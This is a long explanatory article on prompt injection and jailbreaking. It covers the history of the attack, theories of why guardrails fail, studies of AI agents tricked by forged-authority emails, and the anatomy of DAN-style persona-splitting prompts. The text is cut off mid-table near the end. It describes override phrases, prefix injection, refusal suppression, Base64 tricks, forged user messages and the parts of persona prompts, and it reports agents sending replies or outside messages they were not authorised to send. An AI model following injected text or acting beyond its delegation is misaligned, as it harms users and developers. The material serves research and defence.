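# Prompt injection against language model guardrails: direct, indirect and multiple-persona attacks

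## How language models receive instructions, and what prompt injection is

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, the kind of program behind assistants like ChatGPT. The attacker writes text that makes the model treat the attacker's instructions as authoritative when they are not, and follow them instead of the developer's or the user's. The attacker may type the text directly into the product, or leave it in a web page, email or file that the model will later read for someone else. Neither version requires a stolen password or programming skill, and ordinary sentences are often enough.

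Security practitioners rank prompt injection as a very high risk. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes a list of the ten worst risks in applications built on language models, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reported in August 2026 that prompt injection had come first for the third year running. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), by the security vendor Invicti, reports that a vote makes up three quarters of the ranking and a collection of 7,714 recorded incidents makes up the rest. On the incidents alone, prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten. OWASP attributes the low incident count to defenders' existing efforts, but the count would also be low if the databases missed most injections, so it is weak evidence of how serious the risk is.

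### One sequence of tokens

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words turned into numbers. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for each token that could come next. The surrounding software picks one, adds it to the end and runs the model again, until the reply is complete.

A chat assistant applies this same process to a sequence with a particular layout. The system prompt comes first and contains the developer's standing instructions, for example to translate everything the model receives into French. The user's messages and the model's replies follow in turn. Some models can also use tools to take actions, such as sending email or running code, and a model set up this way is called an agent. When an agent opens a web page or a file, the software adds the contents to the end of the same sequence.

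Role tags separate these parts and show whether the text after them comes from the developer, the user, the model or a tool. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) contrasts ordinary computer programs, which have separate channels for different kinds of input, with agents, which keep all their input in one memory divided only by role tags. The paper classes the system prompt and the user's prompt as trusted, tool results as untrusted, and the databases and training sets that feed the model as partly trusted.

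Those classes describe how people would like the model to treat the text, but no mechanism in the model enforces them. A role tag is one or a few tokens, and it influences the output only through what the model learned in training. Other features of the text can counteract that influence. Willison (2026), in *15 posts tagged “jailbreaking”*, discusses work by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell in which the style of a passage affected how models treated it.

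### Three layers of guardrail

A guardrail is any measure that keeps a model within its rules, and most products have three layers of them.

Before releasing a model, its developer trains it to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help building a weapon. This safety training changes the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so its effects carry over to every product that uses the model. System-prompt rules apply to a single product. For example, a bank might instruct its assistant to discuss only banking. These rules are plain text at the start of the sequence, and they work only to the extent that the model follows them. Filters are separate programs, sometimes smaller language models, that check the input before the main model processes it or the output before anyone sees it.

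A jailbreak is a prompt that targets a model's safety training by trying to get it to produce content it was trained to refuse. Direct injection is typed in by the person using the model and mainly targets the rules in the system prompt. Indirect injection is hidden in material the model reads on a user's behalf. Safety training often doesn't stop it, because the action it requests, such as forwarding an email, would be acceptable if the user had asked for it. The defense then depends on the instruction hierarchy, which is training that teaches the model to rank developer instructions above user instructions and both above tool output. Filters may stop any of these attacks, but only if they scan the text that contains the attack. A filter that scans only what the user types will miss an injection in a document.

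### A translation assistant, attacked twice

Suppose a developer sells a translation service that uses a language model instructed to translate English into French. One customer sends a sentence about a dog and gets it back in French. Another sends a sentence telling the model to ignore the instructions above and print a silly phrase. The model should translate this sentence too, but a vulnerable model prints the phrase instead.

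Riley Goodside demonstrated this in September 2022 on GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model. *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) records the results. GPT-3 had no separate place for a system prompt, so developers sent their own text and the customer's as one string. Goodside then added a warning to the developer's text, saying that the text might contain instructions meant to trick the model and that it must never follow them, but the model still printed the phrase.

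The attacker here is the customer and the victim is the developer, whose product has done something it was not built to do. The attack can do more than embarrass the developer. Willison used the same method to make the model print the developer's instructions, which a company may regard as a trade secret.

An honest customer might instead upload a document that somebody else wrote and ask for a translation. If the writer has put the same sentence in it, perhaps in white letters on a white page, the model reads the sentence as part of the document and prints the silly phrase. The attacker has never touched the service, and the victim is the customer, who may not notice. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes a case with more at stake, in which a recruiter's system scores CVs and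 one candidate's CV contains a hidden instruction to approve it for interview.

The translator can only print words, so an attack on it does little damage. An assistant that can read an inbox and send email could do more, because an attacker could use the planted sentence to request exfiltration, meaning the transfer of private data to a place the attacker can read. Research has accordingly shifted towards agents of this kind. Wang and colleagues gathered 37 attack papers up to October 2025 and classed 17 as direct injection, mostly foundational studies, and 20 as indirect injection, which includes most of the work on agents. They also recognise a supply-chain form, in which the attacker plants the text in a training set or in a database from which the model retrieves documents.

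### Where the names come from

People were describing the attack in May 2022, slightly earlier than it is usually dated. That month, Jonathan Cefalu of the company Preamble reported it to OpenAI as "command injection", and a Twitter user wrote of a "prompt-injection attack". The name spread after 12 September 2022, when Simon Willison, a software developer with a widely read blog, proposed it in his post on Goodside's examples.

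Later that year, Fábio Perez and Ian Ribeiro published *Ignore Previous Prompt*, an early systematic study that divided attacks by aim into goal hijacking, where the attacker makes the model do a different task, and prompt leaking, where the attacker makes it reveal its instructions. Goodside's and Willison's demonstrations fit that scheme, and both were direct. In February 2023, Kai Greshake and colleagues described the indirect form in *Not what you've signed up for*. They pointed out that an application that fetches outside material lets strangers write into the model's input, and they reported successful attacks on several systems, including GPT-4.

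### The comparison with SQL injection

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, a well-known flaw in web software. Programs use SQL to query databases. A vulnerable program builds its query by inserting whatever a visitor typed, such as a username, directly into a line of SQL. A visitor who types a quotation mark and then a command can make the database run that command, which in Willison's example deletes the table of users. Parameterised queries prevent this because the program sends the query with a placeholder and sends the username separately, so the database never interprets the username as a command.

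In 2022 Willison hoped for something similar in language models, with one slot for instructions and another for data. A reader told him that one version of GPT-3 already took instructions and input separately, but that injections placed in the input still worked. Goodside tried putting the customer's text in quotation marks, as a common data format does. Brian Mastenbrook got past this by writing text inside the quotation marks that looked like a finished translation followed by the start of a new one. Within the week Willison (2022), in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection*, admitted that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had "no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection". By April 2023 he considered the two-slot solution extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the current design of language models.

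David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, goes further and calls the comparison dangerous, because it leads people with a web security background to expect a complete fix. A database engine carries out instructions and stores data or uses it in queries, and parameterised queries enforce that difference. Inside a language model, he writes, "there is only ever ‘next token’". Training a model to favour instructions over data, or marking the data as data, adds a distinction on top of a technology that has none. He concludes that prompt injection may well never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection can be.

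He suggests comparing the model instead to a "confused deputy", a program with high privileges that someone with lower privileges tricks into using them on their behalf. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls a language model "inherently confusable", so developers should plan to limit the damage and should keep such models out of systems that cannot tolerate the remaining risk. His argument shows that the design of language models offers no guarantee, but only measurement can show how often a well-trained model mistakes data for an instruction.

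### Whether a jailbreak is a prompt injection

People have disagreed about the boundary between prompt injection and jailbreaking almost from the start. Willison (2024) distinguishes them by whether an application has joined trusted text from a developer with untrusted text from somebody else, a test that maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces. If it has not, there is no prompt injection. For example, someone who persuades a model with no developer instructions to explain how to make a poison has jailbroken it.

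OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* uses the wider sense, in which jailbreaking is "a form of prompt injection". Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* notes that MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, also classifies jailbreaking this way. The US standards agency NIST did the same in a taxonomy that Willison criticised in January 2024, in a note among his *51 items tagged “promptinjection”* (2024).

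"Prompt injection" can reasonably be used in the wider sense that includes jailbreaking, since both attacks steer a model with carefully chosen input and one term is simpler than two. But the wider sense can mislead buyers. Pillar Security, which itself sells security products, observes that vendors advertise "prompt injection protection" without specifying which attacks they mean, so a buyer who wants to stop malicious instructions in emails may get a tool that detects offensive requests instead. Sander Schulhoff, who organised HackAPrompt, a public contest in attacking models, had always considered jailbreaking a subset of prompt injection until an online exchange persuaded him otherwise, as he explains in *Prompt Injection VS Jailbreaking* (2024). Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking* lists Goodside, Willison and Greshake among those who took part in the exchange.

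Recent surveys tend to separate prompt injection from jailbreaking. Wang and colleagues left papers on jailbreaking out of their collection. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, divides an agent into seven layers, placing jailbreaking at the layer of the underlying model and prompt injection at the layer where tools run. Chu argues that a control at one layer cannot detect an attack confined to another. This placement suits indirect injection better than direct injection, since Goodside's sentence worked on the translation service even though it had no tools. However, Willison concedes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that many people now take "prompt injection" to mean simply injecting prompts into a model.

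"Jailbreak" describes a result, the production of forbidden content, while "prompt injection" describes a method, making text appear to have authority it lacks. This distinction resolves much of the disagreement over the two terms. A message that poses as a note from the developer and asks for forbidden content is both. Patiently coaxing a model into producing such content is only a jailbreak, and the trick on the translator is only an injection.

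Persona splitting is mostly a jailbreaking technique. It uses role-play to assign the model two or more personas, at least one that follows the rules and one that is said to be free of them. The user then asks for the answer the unrestricted persona would give. Few sources name this technique separately. Learn Prompting uses the broader label "pretending", other writers speak of role-play or persona attacks, and users call the most famous family of such prompts DAN, for "do anything now". All of these names also cover prompts with a single persona.

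### Attack success rate

Most experiments on these attacks report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal under the study's own scoring rule. If 30 of 200 attempts succeed, the rate is 15%. Rates from different studies are rarely comparable.

One reason is the choice of what to count. If 50 forbidden requests are each tried in ten different wordings, and exactly one wording succeeds for each request, the success rate is 10% counted by attempt (50 out of 500) but 100% counted by request. Repetition has a similar effect. If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>, so an attack that works 5% of the time has about a 64% chance of working at least once in 20 tries.

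Studies also use different rules for scoring attacks. One study of jailbreaks may count every reply that is not a refusal as a success, even a useless one, while another requires that the reply contain accurate forbidden information. A study of agents may count an attack as successful only if the agent completes the planted action, such as sending an email, or may also count attempts.

An attack's success rate can depend more on the attacker's effort than on anything else. *Prompt injection* (Willison, 2025) reviews *The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 paper by Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and twelve others that tested 12 published defences against both injection and jailbreaks. Fixed attack texts succeeded 28% of the time against Spotlighting, which marks outside text as data, and never against MELON, another defence. Adaptive attacks, which are designed or revised with knowledge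 of the defence they face, succeeded 99% of the time against Spotlighting and 89% of the time against MELON.

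## Theoretical arguments about why models can be injected

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues broke 12 defences, but that doesn't settle whether a better one could hold. Some theorists doubt that it could. One argument from 2023 is that the weakness comes from how developers train models, and another from the same year relies on a theorem about the statistics of text. Both were made to explain jailbreaks, so applying them to injection requires a further inference. An argument from May 2026 is directly about injection and depends on what an agent can know about who is making a request and who authorised it.

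### Conflicting objectives and gaps in safety training

A chat model learns to predict text in pretraining, then learns to follow instructions and refuse certain requests. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes two ways this combination fails.

"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" gives competing objectives as one reason these attacks work. An attacker can write a prompt so that refusing it would go against what the model learned in its other training. In an attack called prefix injection, the user asks for something forbidden and also asks the model to begin its reply with a cheerful phrase of agreement. The phrase is harmless, and instruction training penalises refusing harmless requests, so the model writes it. A refusal is then an unlikely continuation, because people who have just agreed enthusiastically seldom refuse in the next sentence, so the model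 goes on to answer. Refusal suppression works in a similar way, by forbidding the words that refusals usually contain.

The other failure is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more material than safety training does, so a model acquires abilities it hasn't been trained to use safely. For example, GPT-4 could follow instructions written in Base64, which encodes data as letters, digits and symbols, but its safety training probably included few or no requests in that form.

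Wei and colleagues tested attacks of both kinds on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, using 32 harmful requests adapted from the two companies' own safety testing. They labelled the replies by hand and counted any on-topic answer as a success, whatever its quality. When they replaced the cheerful phrase in prefix injection with a plain "Hello!", the success rate on GPT-4 fell from 22% to 6%. When they reversed the rules in refusal suppression, so that the prompt encouraged apologies, the rate fell from 25% to 0%. The theory predicts both drops, but the first was only from seven successes to two, and neither prefix worked on Claude.

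Combined attacks succeeded much more often than single techniques. On Claude, prefix injection succeeded for 0% of requests, refusal suppression for 16% and Base64 for 38%, while a prompt combining them succeeded for 66%. The most elaborate combination reached 94% on GPT-4 and 81% on Claude, with similar rates on 317 further requests that the researchers had not seen when they designed the attacks. For each of the original 32 requests, at least one of 28 attacks worked on each model. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) likewise starts from the hypothesis that a model can withstand several techniques separately and still fail when an attacker combines them.

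Wei and colleagues argue that larger models would not solve the problem. OpenAI's training objective for InstructGPT, a predecessor of GPT-4, includes terms that keep the model close to its pretrained version, so the method itself involves some trade-off against safety. Greater ability can also create new weaknesses. The smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo could not understand Base64, and attacks using it succeeded only 3% of the time, against 34% for GPT-4. However, GPT-3.5 Turbo was more vulnerable to a popular role-play prompt called AIM, which succeeded for 97% of requests, against 75% on GPT-4. The researchers conclude that safety measures need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, since a filter that cannot read Base64, for example, will miss a harmful request written in it.

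Training against a particular kind of attack can work. Anthropic had apparently trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role-play, and the AIM attack failed on every request. (The paper's text gives a 0% success rate for all role-play attacks, but its results list 9% for one of the four popular prompts.) However, Claude also refused a harmless request framed as role-play, and it remained vulnerable to other attacks.

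All this evidence comes from outside the models. Wei and colleagues had no access to the weights or the training data, and they acknowledge that they could confirm their account only indirectly. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called their account "a prominent hypothesis" and the reasons for the failures "insufficiently understood". Under this account, a different training method might avoid the conflict, and Wei and colleagues suggest bringing human values into pretraining.

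The argument extends to indirect injection only if training in the instruction hierarchy has similar gaps. For example, a model that has learned to ignore commands in web pages might still obey them in an unfamiliar file format. That seems likely, but these experiments did not test it.

### A model as a mixture of good and bad components

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, sought a result that would hold for any training method that makes bad behaviour rare without removing it. They describe a model as a probability distribution over text, and they split that distribution in two:

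P = *a*P<sub>bad</sub> + (1 − *a*)P<sub>good</sub>

Here P<sub>bad</sub> is a distribution that produces badly behaved text, P<sub>good</sub> is one that produces well-behaved text, and *a* is the weight of the bad component before any prompt, which safety training makes small. The components can be thought of as sources of training text, such as hostile forums and polite ones.

The weights change when a prompt arrives. Let *R* be the probability of the prompt under the bad component divided by its probability under the good one. By Bayes' rule, the bad component's weight in the next sentence is

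*aR* / (*aR* + 1 − *a*)

A prompt that is much more typical of the bad component therefore shifts the model towards it. For illustration, suppose the bad component's initial weight *a* is 0.001 and each sentence of the prompt is three times more likely under the bad component. After three sentences, the likelihood ratio *R* is 27 and the bad component's weight is still under 3%. After six sentences, *R* is 729 and the weight is about 42%. The weight rises to about 69% after seven sentences and about 98% after ten.

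Now suppose better safety training reduces *a* from one in a thousand to one in a million. The attacker then needs 13 sentences to get past 50%, instead of seven. Each sentence multiplies the attacker's advantage, so the attacker can overcome even a large reduction in *a* with only a few more sentences.

The theorem makes this general. Let γ be a negative score, on a scale from −1 for very bad behaviour to +1 for very good, and suppose the bad component scores γ or lower on average after any prompt. For any small margin ε, there is then a prompt that brings the whole model's expected score below γ + ε, with a length in sentences of

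(1/β)(log(1/*a*) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

The quantity β measures how easy it is to tell the two components apart. When the prompt is text sampled from the bad component, each additional sentence raises the logarithm of *R* by more than β on average. In the example above, that increase is the logarithm of 3, or about 1.1.

The split into components costs nothing, since anyone can sort a model's sources of text into two groups. The strong assumptions concern what the groups are like:

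- The bad component must have a weight above zero and stay bad after every possible prompt. This is a stronger condition than giving some bad sentence a tiny probability.
- The two components must remain distinguishable however long the prompt becomes. If they grow more alike, the attacker gains less from each sentence.
- Every sentence must have a true behaviour score, and the result covers only the next sentence the model writes.
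- The weights must stay fixed while the model runs. The theorem describes the model alone, so it does not rule out protection from a separate filter that blocks the prompt.

Under some further assumptions, Wolf and colleagues show that a protective system prompt only makes the required attack longer, roughly in proportion to the prompt's length. In a conversation, the attacker must also outweigh the model's refusals, which add well-behaved text to the sequence.

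Nobody can extract the true components from a real model, so the researchers made a stand-in by fine-tuning a copy of Meta's Llama 2 13B chat to produce disagreeable statements. They then prompted the original model with text from the copy. The original's output became more like the copy's within about three sentences, and a protective system prompt delayed the shift by about one sentence. This matches the predicted pattern, but a disagreeable tone is a mild failing, and the test does not show that the same process makes an agent forward someone's email. For injection, the "bad" component would have to be something like text in which people carry out whatever commands a document contains. Whether models have such a component, with the properties the theorem requires, is an empirical question.

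### Role-players and the Waluigi effect

A less formal version of the mixture is the idea that a chatbot plays characters. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) distinguishes the simulator, which is the underlying model together with the software that samples its output, from the simulacra, which are the characters it can produce. Because the training text covers both good and bad human behaviour, the simulator can also produce unpleasant characters, and a jailbreak is a way of getting it to produce one. On this view, an attacker who uses persona splitting asks for such a character by name.

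The role-play framing is mainly a way of talking about models. In a footnote to *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), Shanahan remarks that it allows people to use human terms for a model's behaviour "with a degree of impunity". The framing gives a reason to expect that persona prompts will sometimes work, but no estimate of how often.

Cleo Nardo's *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* (2023) argues that training a model to have a good property makes it easier to get the exact opposite out of it. The effect is named after the villainous double of Luigi, a Nintendo hero. One reason is that stories are full of rule-followers who turn out to be rebels. Another is that a rude character may pretend to be polite, but a truly polite character is never rude, so a single rude reply rules out the polite character while polite replies never fully rule out the rude one. Nardo infers that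 a chatbot will tend to fall into the bad character and stay there.

A model that could be playing either a polite character or a rude impostor will not inevitably slide into the impostor, even if its memory is short. Suppose the two characters start out equally likely, the polite one is always polite, and the impostor is polite half the time. Each polite reply then doubles the odds in favour of the polite character, so after five of them the impostor's probability is about 3%. Over the whole conversation, the chance that a rude reply ever appears is only 50%. A short memory does raise the risk, because old polite replies drop out of the model's input and stop counting.

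There is little evidence on whether safety training makes the opposite behaviour easier to elicit. Wolf and colleagues estimated that β was about five times larger for the safety-trained Llama 2 than for the pretrained version. This would mean that training had made bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out with a prompt, though they leave this as a conjecture. *thoughts on the waluigi effect*, a reply to Nardo, argues that training for a simple property already present in the data should not make its opposite easier to elicit. Claude v1.3, which had apparently been trained against harmful role-play, resisted AIM completely.

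LessWrong's short entry *Waluigi Effect* counts DAN and most other chatbot jailbreaks as examples of the effect. Other explanations fit DAN's success just as well. Wei and colleagues attribute it to competing objectives, because the prompt gives dense instructions for playing the character and tells the model to begin its answers with the character's name. Distinguishing these explanations would require measurements inside a model, such as probes for the role it assigns to a passage.

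### Contextual integrity

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, doubt that separating instructions from data is the right goal for agents. In their example, an email asks for a travel refund and mentions that the department head has approved it. The email contains no hidden command, and the right response depends on whether the approval is real. An assistant that disregards everything an email asserts will also disregard real approvals.

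Contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, holds that a flow of information is appropriate when it fits the norms of its setting. Each norm has five parameters: the sender, the receiver, the subject of the information, the type of information, and the transmission principle, which is the condition that permits the flow. For example, a doctor may send a patient's test results to a specialist if the patient has agreed. If the receiver is the patient's employer instead, sending the results breaks the norm.

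Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian apply the parameters of contextual integrity to any action an agent might take. The sender is whoever requested the action, the receiver is whoever gets the result, and the subject is the person whose data or interests are at stake. The information type becomes the action itself, such as sending a confirmation, and the transmission principle becomes the authority for it, normally the user's permission. An injection gives one of these parameters a false value. Text disguised as a message from the developer falsifies the sender, and a claim that the user has already agreed falsifies the transmission principle.

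One theoretical argument is that no fixed policy can stop all prompt injection attacks without also blocking some genuine requests. Suppose an assistant reads an email thread containing a message, apparently from its user, that permits it to confirm deliveries. The text is the same whether the user or an attacker wrote it. If the assistant acts on the message with probability *p*, it errs with probability *p* when the message is forged and 1 − *p* when it is genuine. These error rates add up to 1, so at least one of them is 50% or more, and the same would be true of a human secretary who had only that text.

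Getting all five parameters right may not be enough either. An email might claim that an important client has been waiting since Monday and may leave. A quick reply serves the user if that is true, but an attacker could make the same appeal to the user's interests with a false claim.

### Emails that differ in one clause

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian built 4,200 pairs of business emails to test existing defences. The emails in each pair are nearly identical, but one contains a clause asserting authority, such as a claim that company policy already allows the assistant to reply, and the other has a neutral clause in its place. Neither email uses stock injection phrases, such as telling the model to ignore its instructions.

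Two versions of Prompt Guard, Meta's injection detector, had AUROCs of 0.43 and 0.59 when distinguishing the authority-asserting emails from the neutral ones. AUROC is the chance that the detector gives a random authority-asserting email a higher score than a random neutral one, so guessing scores 0.5. The result is fairly unsurprising, because whether an assertion of authority is false depends on what the user has permitted, and the detector receives only the email. It still shows that a filter looking for suspicious wording offers little protection against plausible false claims.

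The researchers then gave the emails to two models that could send replies. One was Llama 3.3 70B and the other was SecAlign, a version of it that had undergone further training to resist injection. The user had asked only for something like a summary, so the right number of replies was zero. The models sent replies at these rates:

| Model | Neutral emails | Emails asserting authority |
|---|---|---|
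| Llama 3.3 70B | 49.8% | 54.0% |
| SecAlign 70B | 85.1% | 88.2% |

The main finding is that both models often act without permission, and SecAlign does so more often, whether or not the email tries to deceive it. False authority added only three or four percentage points for either model. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that SecAlign's training targeted the surface patterns of injection, or assumed a simpler setting in which outside text should never lead to action.

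Neither model sent anything in response to 4,300 more conventional injections written by people. But when the user had asked for a warning about suspicious content, SecAlign flagged 54.6% of the injections and the original Llama flagged 89.8%.

### Attacks on the context

The paired emails were fixed, but in a further experiment Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote attack emails against an assistant running on the same model and revised them in response to feedback. It had up to 15 attempts in each of three independent runs per scenario. Across 150 scenarios, it obtained an unauthorised reply in 96.7%, compared with 0.67% for the fixed emails. Its most common method was to forge an earlier message from the user and quote it in the thread, which the assistant treated as the user's permission. The same emails succeeded against GPT-5.4 in 63.3% of cases, GPT-5.2 in 89.3% and Gemini 3 Pro in 92.6%.

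Persuasion without forgery worked less reliably. It rarely succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6. It reached a 79.0% success rate against GPT-5.2, but the attacking model sometimes broke its own rules by claiming that the user had agreed. The researchers treat that figure as exploratory.

Agents also overstepped when nobody was attacking them. In 300 scenarios, a user delegated one kind of task to an agent, and a colleague later asked for something outside it. Without earlier exchanges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out 29.9% of these requests, Gemini 3 Pro 32.2% and GPT-5.4 36.2%. After up to ten legitimate requests, the rates fell to 7.0%, 24.2% and 24.5%. Earlier exchanges make the limits of the delegation clearer, but an attacker who took part in them could also use them to shift those limits.

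In another 100 scenarios, each thread contained an internal task that the user had authorised and a request to message an outsider, which the user had not authorised. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent the outside message in 6 threads, GPT-5.4 in 34 and GPT-5.2 in 65. Many of these errors came from vague delegation. When the user added one sentence saying that external messages needed approval, GPT-5.2 sent the message in 12 threads and the other two models in none.

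### Verification and the cost of attacks

The claim in the title of *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* is stronger than what the paper proves. The main text presents the impossibility argument as informal, and an appendix proves the narrower result about error rates. That result applies only where a genuine case and a forged one look identical to the agent, and the proof does not show that every deployment has such a pair. The researchers expect these pairs to become more common as agents gain autonomy, which is a forecast about how people will use them.

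Evidence from outside the model can separate the two cases. Before the assistant acts on a message that appears to come from its user, ordinary software could check the mail server's record of what the user sent. Cryptographic signatures can confirm a sender's identity, and the assistant can ask its user. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept this, but they point out that each check covers only some claims, while attackers can keep inventing new ones. For example, a mail server can't confirm that a client is losing patience. A system can instead isolate untrusted data from the part that chooses actions, but it may then miss genuine approvals that arrive by email.

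An attack may exist but still be hard to find. Wolf and colleagues prove that a harmful prompt exists, but they construct it by sampling from a component that no attacker can reach directly. In theory, a limit on prompt length could also protect a well-trained model. Both obstacles look weaker in their experiment, where a fine-tuned copy of the model was a good enough substitute for the component and the attack needed only three sentences, which would fit within any practical limit.

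The email attacks also took few attempts, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeding on its first email in 61.4% of cases. It had information that a stranger writing to a company would not have, namely the target's system prompt and, after a failure, a judge's analysis of the target's response. But its emails also worked on models it had never attacked, so an attacker could practise on one assistant and send the successful emails to another.

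Even when two cases are indistinguishable, the designer still chooses which error to risk, and one error is usually more harmful than the other. Wrongly confirming receipt of a document does little harm, so a designer might let an assistant do this in response to a plausible email. If the email asks for a payment, a short delay while the user checks usually does less harm than a wrong payment.

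## What collections of users' prompts show about persona splitting

Ordinary users developed persona splitting by writing prompts, sharing them online and revising them when they stopped working. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts posted between December 2022 and December 2023 and counted 1,405 of them as jailbreaks.

### Gathering and grouping the prompts

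Shen and colleagues drew on 14 sources: three Reddit forums, six servers on the chat service Discord, three prompt-sharing websites and two existing datasets. They relied largely on users' labels to decide what counted as a jailbreak. For example, they included everything on JailbreakChat, a website where users uploaded jailbreak prompts and voted on them. As a check, three people independently labelled a sample of 400 prompts and agreed almost perfectly, but their agreement with one another doesn't show that they agreed with the users' labels.

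Those labels were fairly loose. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) re-examined 2,674 distinct prompts labelled as jailbreaks in the data that Shen's team released, up from 1,405 in the original analysis. Only 938 were universal jailbreaks, which a user can combine with any forbidden request. Another 1,036 were single-purpose role-plays, often long stories meant to draw explicit content from a model.

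Shen and colleagues sorted their 1,405 prompts into 131 groups by similarity of wording. They counted the single-character edits needed to turn each prompt into every other, linked the pairs that were similar enough, and ran an algorithm that finds clusters of linked prompts. This method is good at finding copies and edited versions, but it can put two prompts with the same structure in different groups if their wording differs, so the number of groups is not a count of techniques.

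About 91% of the groups had fewer than nine prompts. On average, each of these small groups appeared on two sources, came from two accounts and circulated for 42 days. The larger groups averaged seven sources, 24 accounts and 208 days. Shen and colleagues suggest that people keep sharing the prompts that work, but effectiveness can't explain much of this difference in spread. On GPT-3.5, prompts sampled from the smaller groups succeeded 64.4% of the time, compared with 68.5% for the larger ones.

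Of the 803 accounts that posted jailbreaks, 632 did so only once, while 28 continued for more than 100 days. The most prolific account refined and shared 36 prompts on Discord over 250 days. Prompts usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached the websites 23 days later on average. One group of prompts took 109 days to get from Discord to the websites, apparently because its users asked others not to post them publicly, where developers might notice. A collection built from public pages will therefore include some prompts late and omit others.

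### How many prompts relied on pretending

Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*, classified 78 prompts that they had taken from JailbreakChat by 27 April 2023. Three of the researchers sorted the prompts independently, then compared their results and revised the categories until they agreed on ten patterns. They grouped the patterns into three types:

- Pretending changes the setting of a request but not its purpose, for example by making the question part of a game.
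- Attention shifting changes the apparent task, for example from answering a question to translating a text or continuing a story.
- Privilege escalation tells the model that it is in a special mode without restrictions.

A prompt could belong to several types. Pretending appeared in 97.4% of the prompts (76 of 78), privilege escalation in 18% and attention shifting in 6%. Liu and colleagues think pretending is common partly because inventing a character is easier than, for example, using a translation trick, which requires knowledge of two languages.

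The 97.4% figure covers all kinds of pretending, including imaginary research experiments and prompts with only one character, so it does not show how common persona splitting was. Judging by the number of test attempts Liu and colleagues report for each pattern, about 70 of the 78 prompts used character role-play, but they did not count how many of these also kept a rule-following persona. All 78 prompts also came from a single website whose users chose what to upload, so the proportions may not match what people were typing into ChatGPT.

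The closest match in the larger collection is a group that Shen and colleagues call "Opposite". Its prompts give the model two roles, one that answers normally and one that always contradicts the first. They came from 14 accounts and circulated from 8 January to 20 August 2023. Other groups may also contain two-role prompts, because Shen and colleagues sorted the prompts by wording.

### The parts of a persona-splitting prompt

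DAN prompts and their successors reuse a few parts, though many lack one or more of them. The central part is a named second persona that supposedly has no rules. Liu and colleagues believe that giving a model a role misleads it more easily than giving it a task, because the forbidden answer then seems part of the fiction. The name also gives the model a label to begin its reply with, which works like prefix injection according to Wei and colleagues' account.

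Many prompts then require two labelled answers, an ordinary one and one from the second persona. The model can refuse in its ordinary voice, as its safety training favours, and still answer in the other. If the second persona must contradict the first, a refusal also indicates what the second answer should be. But under the mixture theorem, the refusal could also work against the attacker, and experiments are needed to determine which effect is larger.

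Some prompts add a penalty for leaving character. In a typical DAN prompt, the persona has a stock of points, losing some with each refusal and gaining some with each answer. The points have no actual effect on the model, so the penalty can only work through the prompt's wording. Presumably the wording sets up a game in which refusing breaks the rules and answering is the way to win.

The last common part is a switch command, a fixed phrase used to return the model to the second persona. If the model starts refusing again later in the conversation, the user can send this phrase instead of pasting in the whole prompt again.

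Jin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *GUARD*, divide such prompts more finely. They analysed 78 prompts from JailbreakChat by word frequency and meaning, and listed eight recurring characteristics. Three describe the persona: its introduction and name, its capabilities, and examples of those capabilities. Two remove restrictions. "Information handling" covers instructions about filtering, and "flexibility and denying limitations" covers what the persona may or may not do. "Response format" includes the labels on the two answers. "Obligation and information generation" requires the persona to answer, and "reminder of capabilities" includes the switching phrase. A points penalty has no category of its own but could fall under either of the last two.

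Jin and colleagues illustrate their list with BetterDAN and AIM. BetterDAN is a clear case of persona splitting, with an ordinary answer, a second answer from the unrestricted persona, and a phrase for restoring that persona. AIM is a character in a story told by another character, and no persona in the prompt follows the rules. The AIM prompt therefore doesn't meet the definition of persona splitting, although it uses many of the same parts.

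The three collections overlap, since all of Liu's and Jin's prompts and 79 of Shen's come from JailbreakChat. Their agreement that role-play was common is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the samples were independent.

### Success on the models of 2023

Shen and colleagues tested five prompts from each of the 11 largest groups. They combined each prompt with 390 questions covering 13 areas that OpenAI's usage policy restricted, and asked every question five times. A reply counted as a success only if it answered the question. The last column below gives the success rate of the most effective prompt.

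| Model | No jailbreak | Average prompt | Best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
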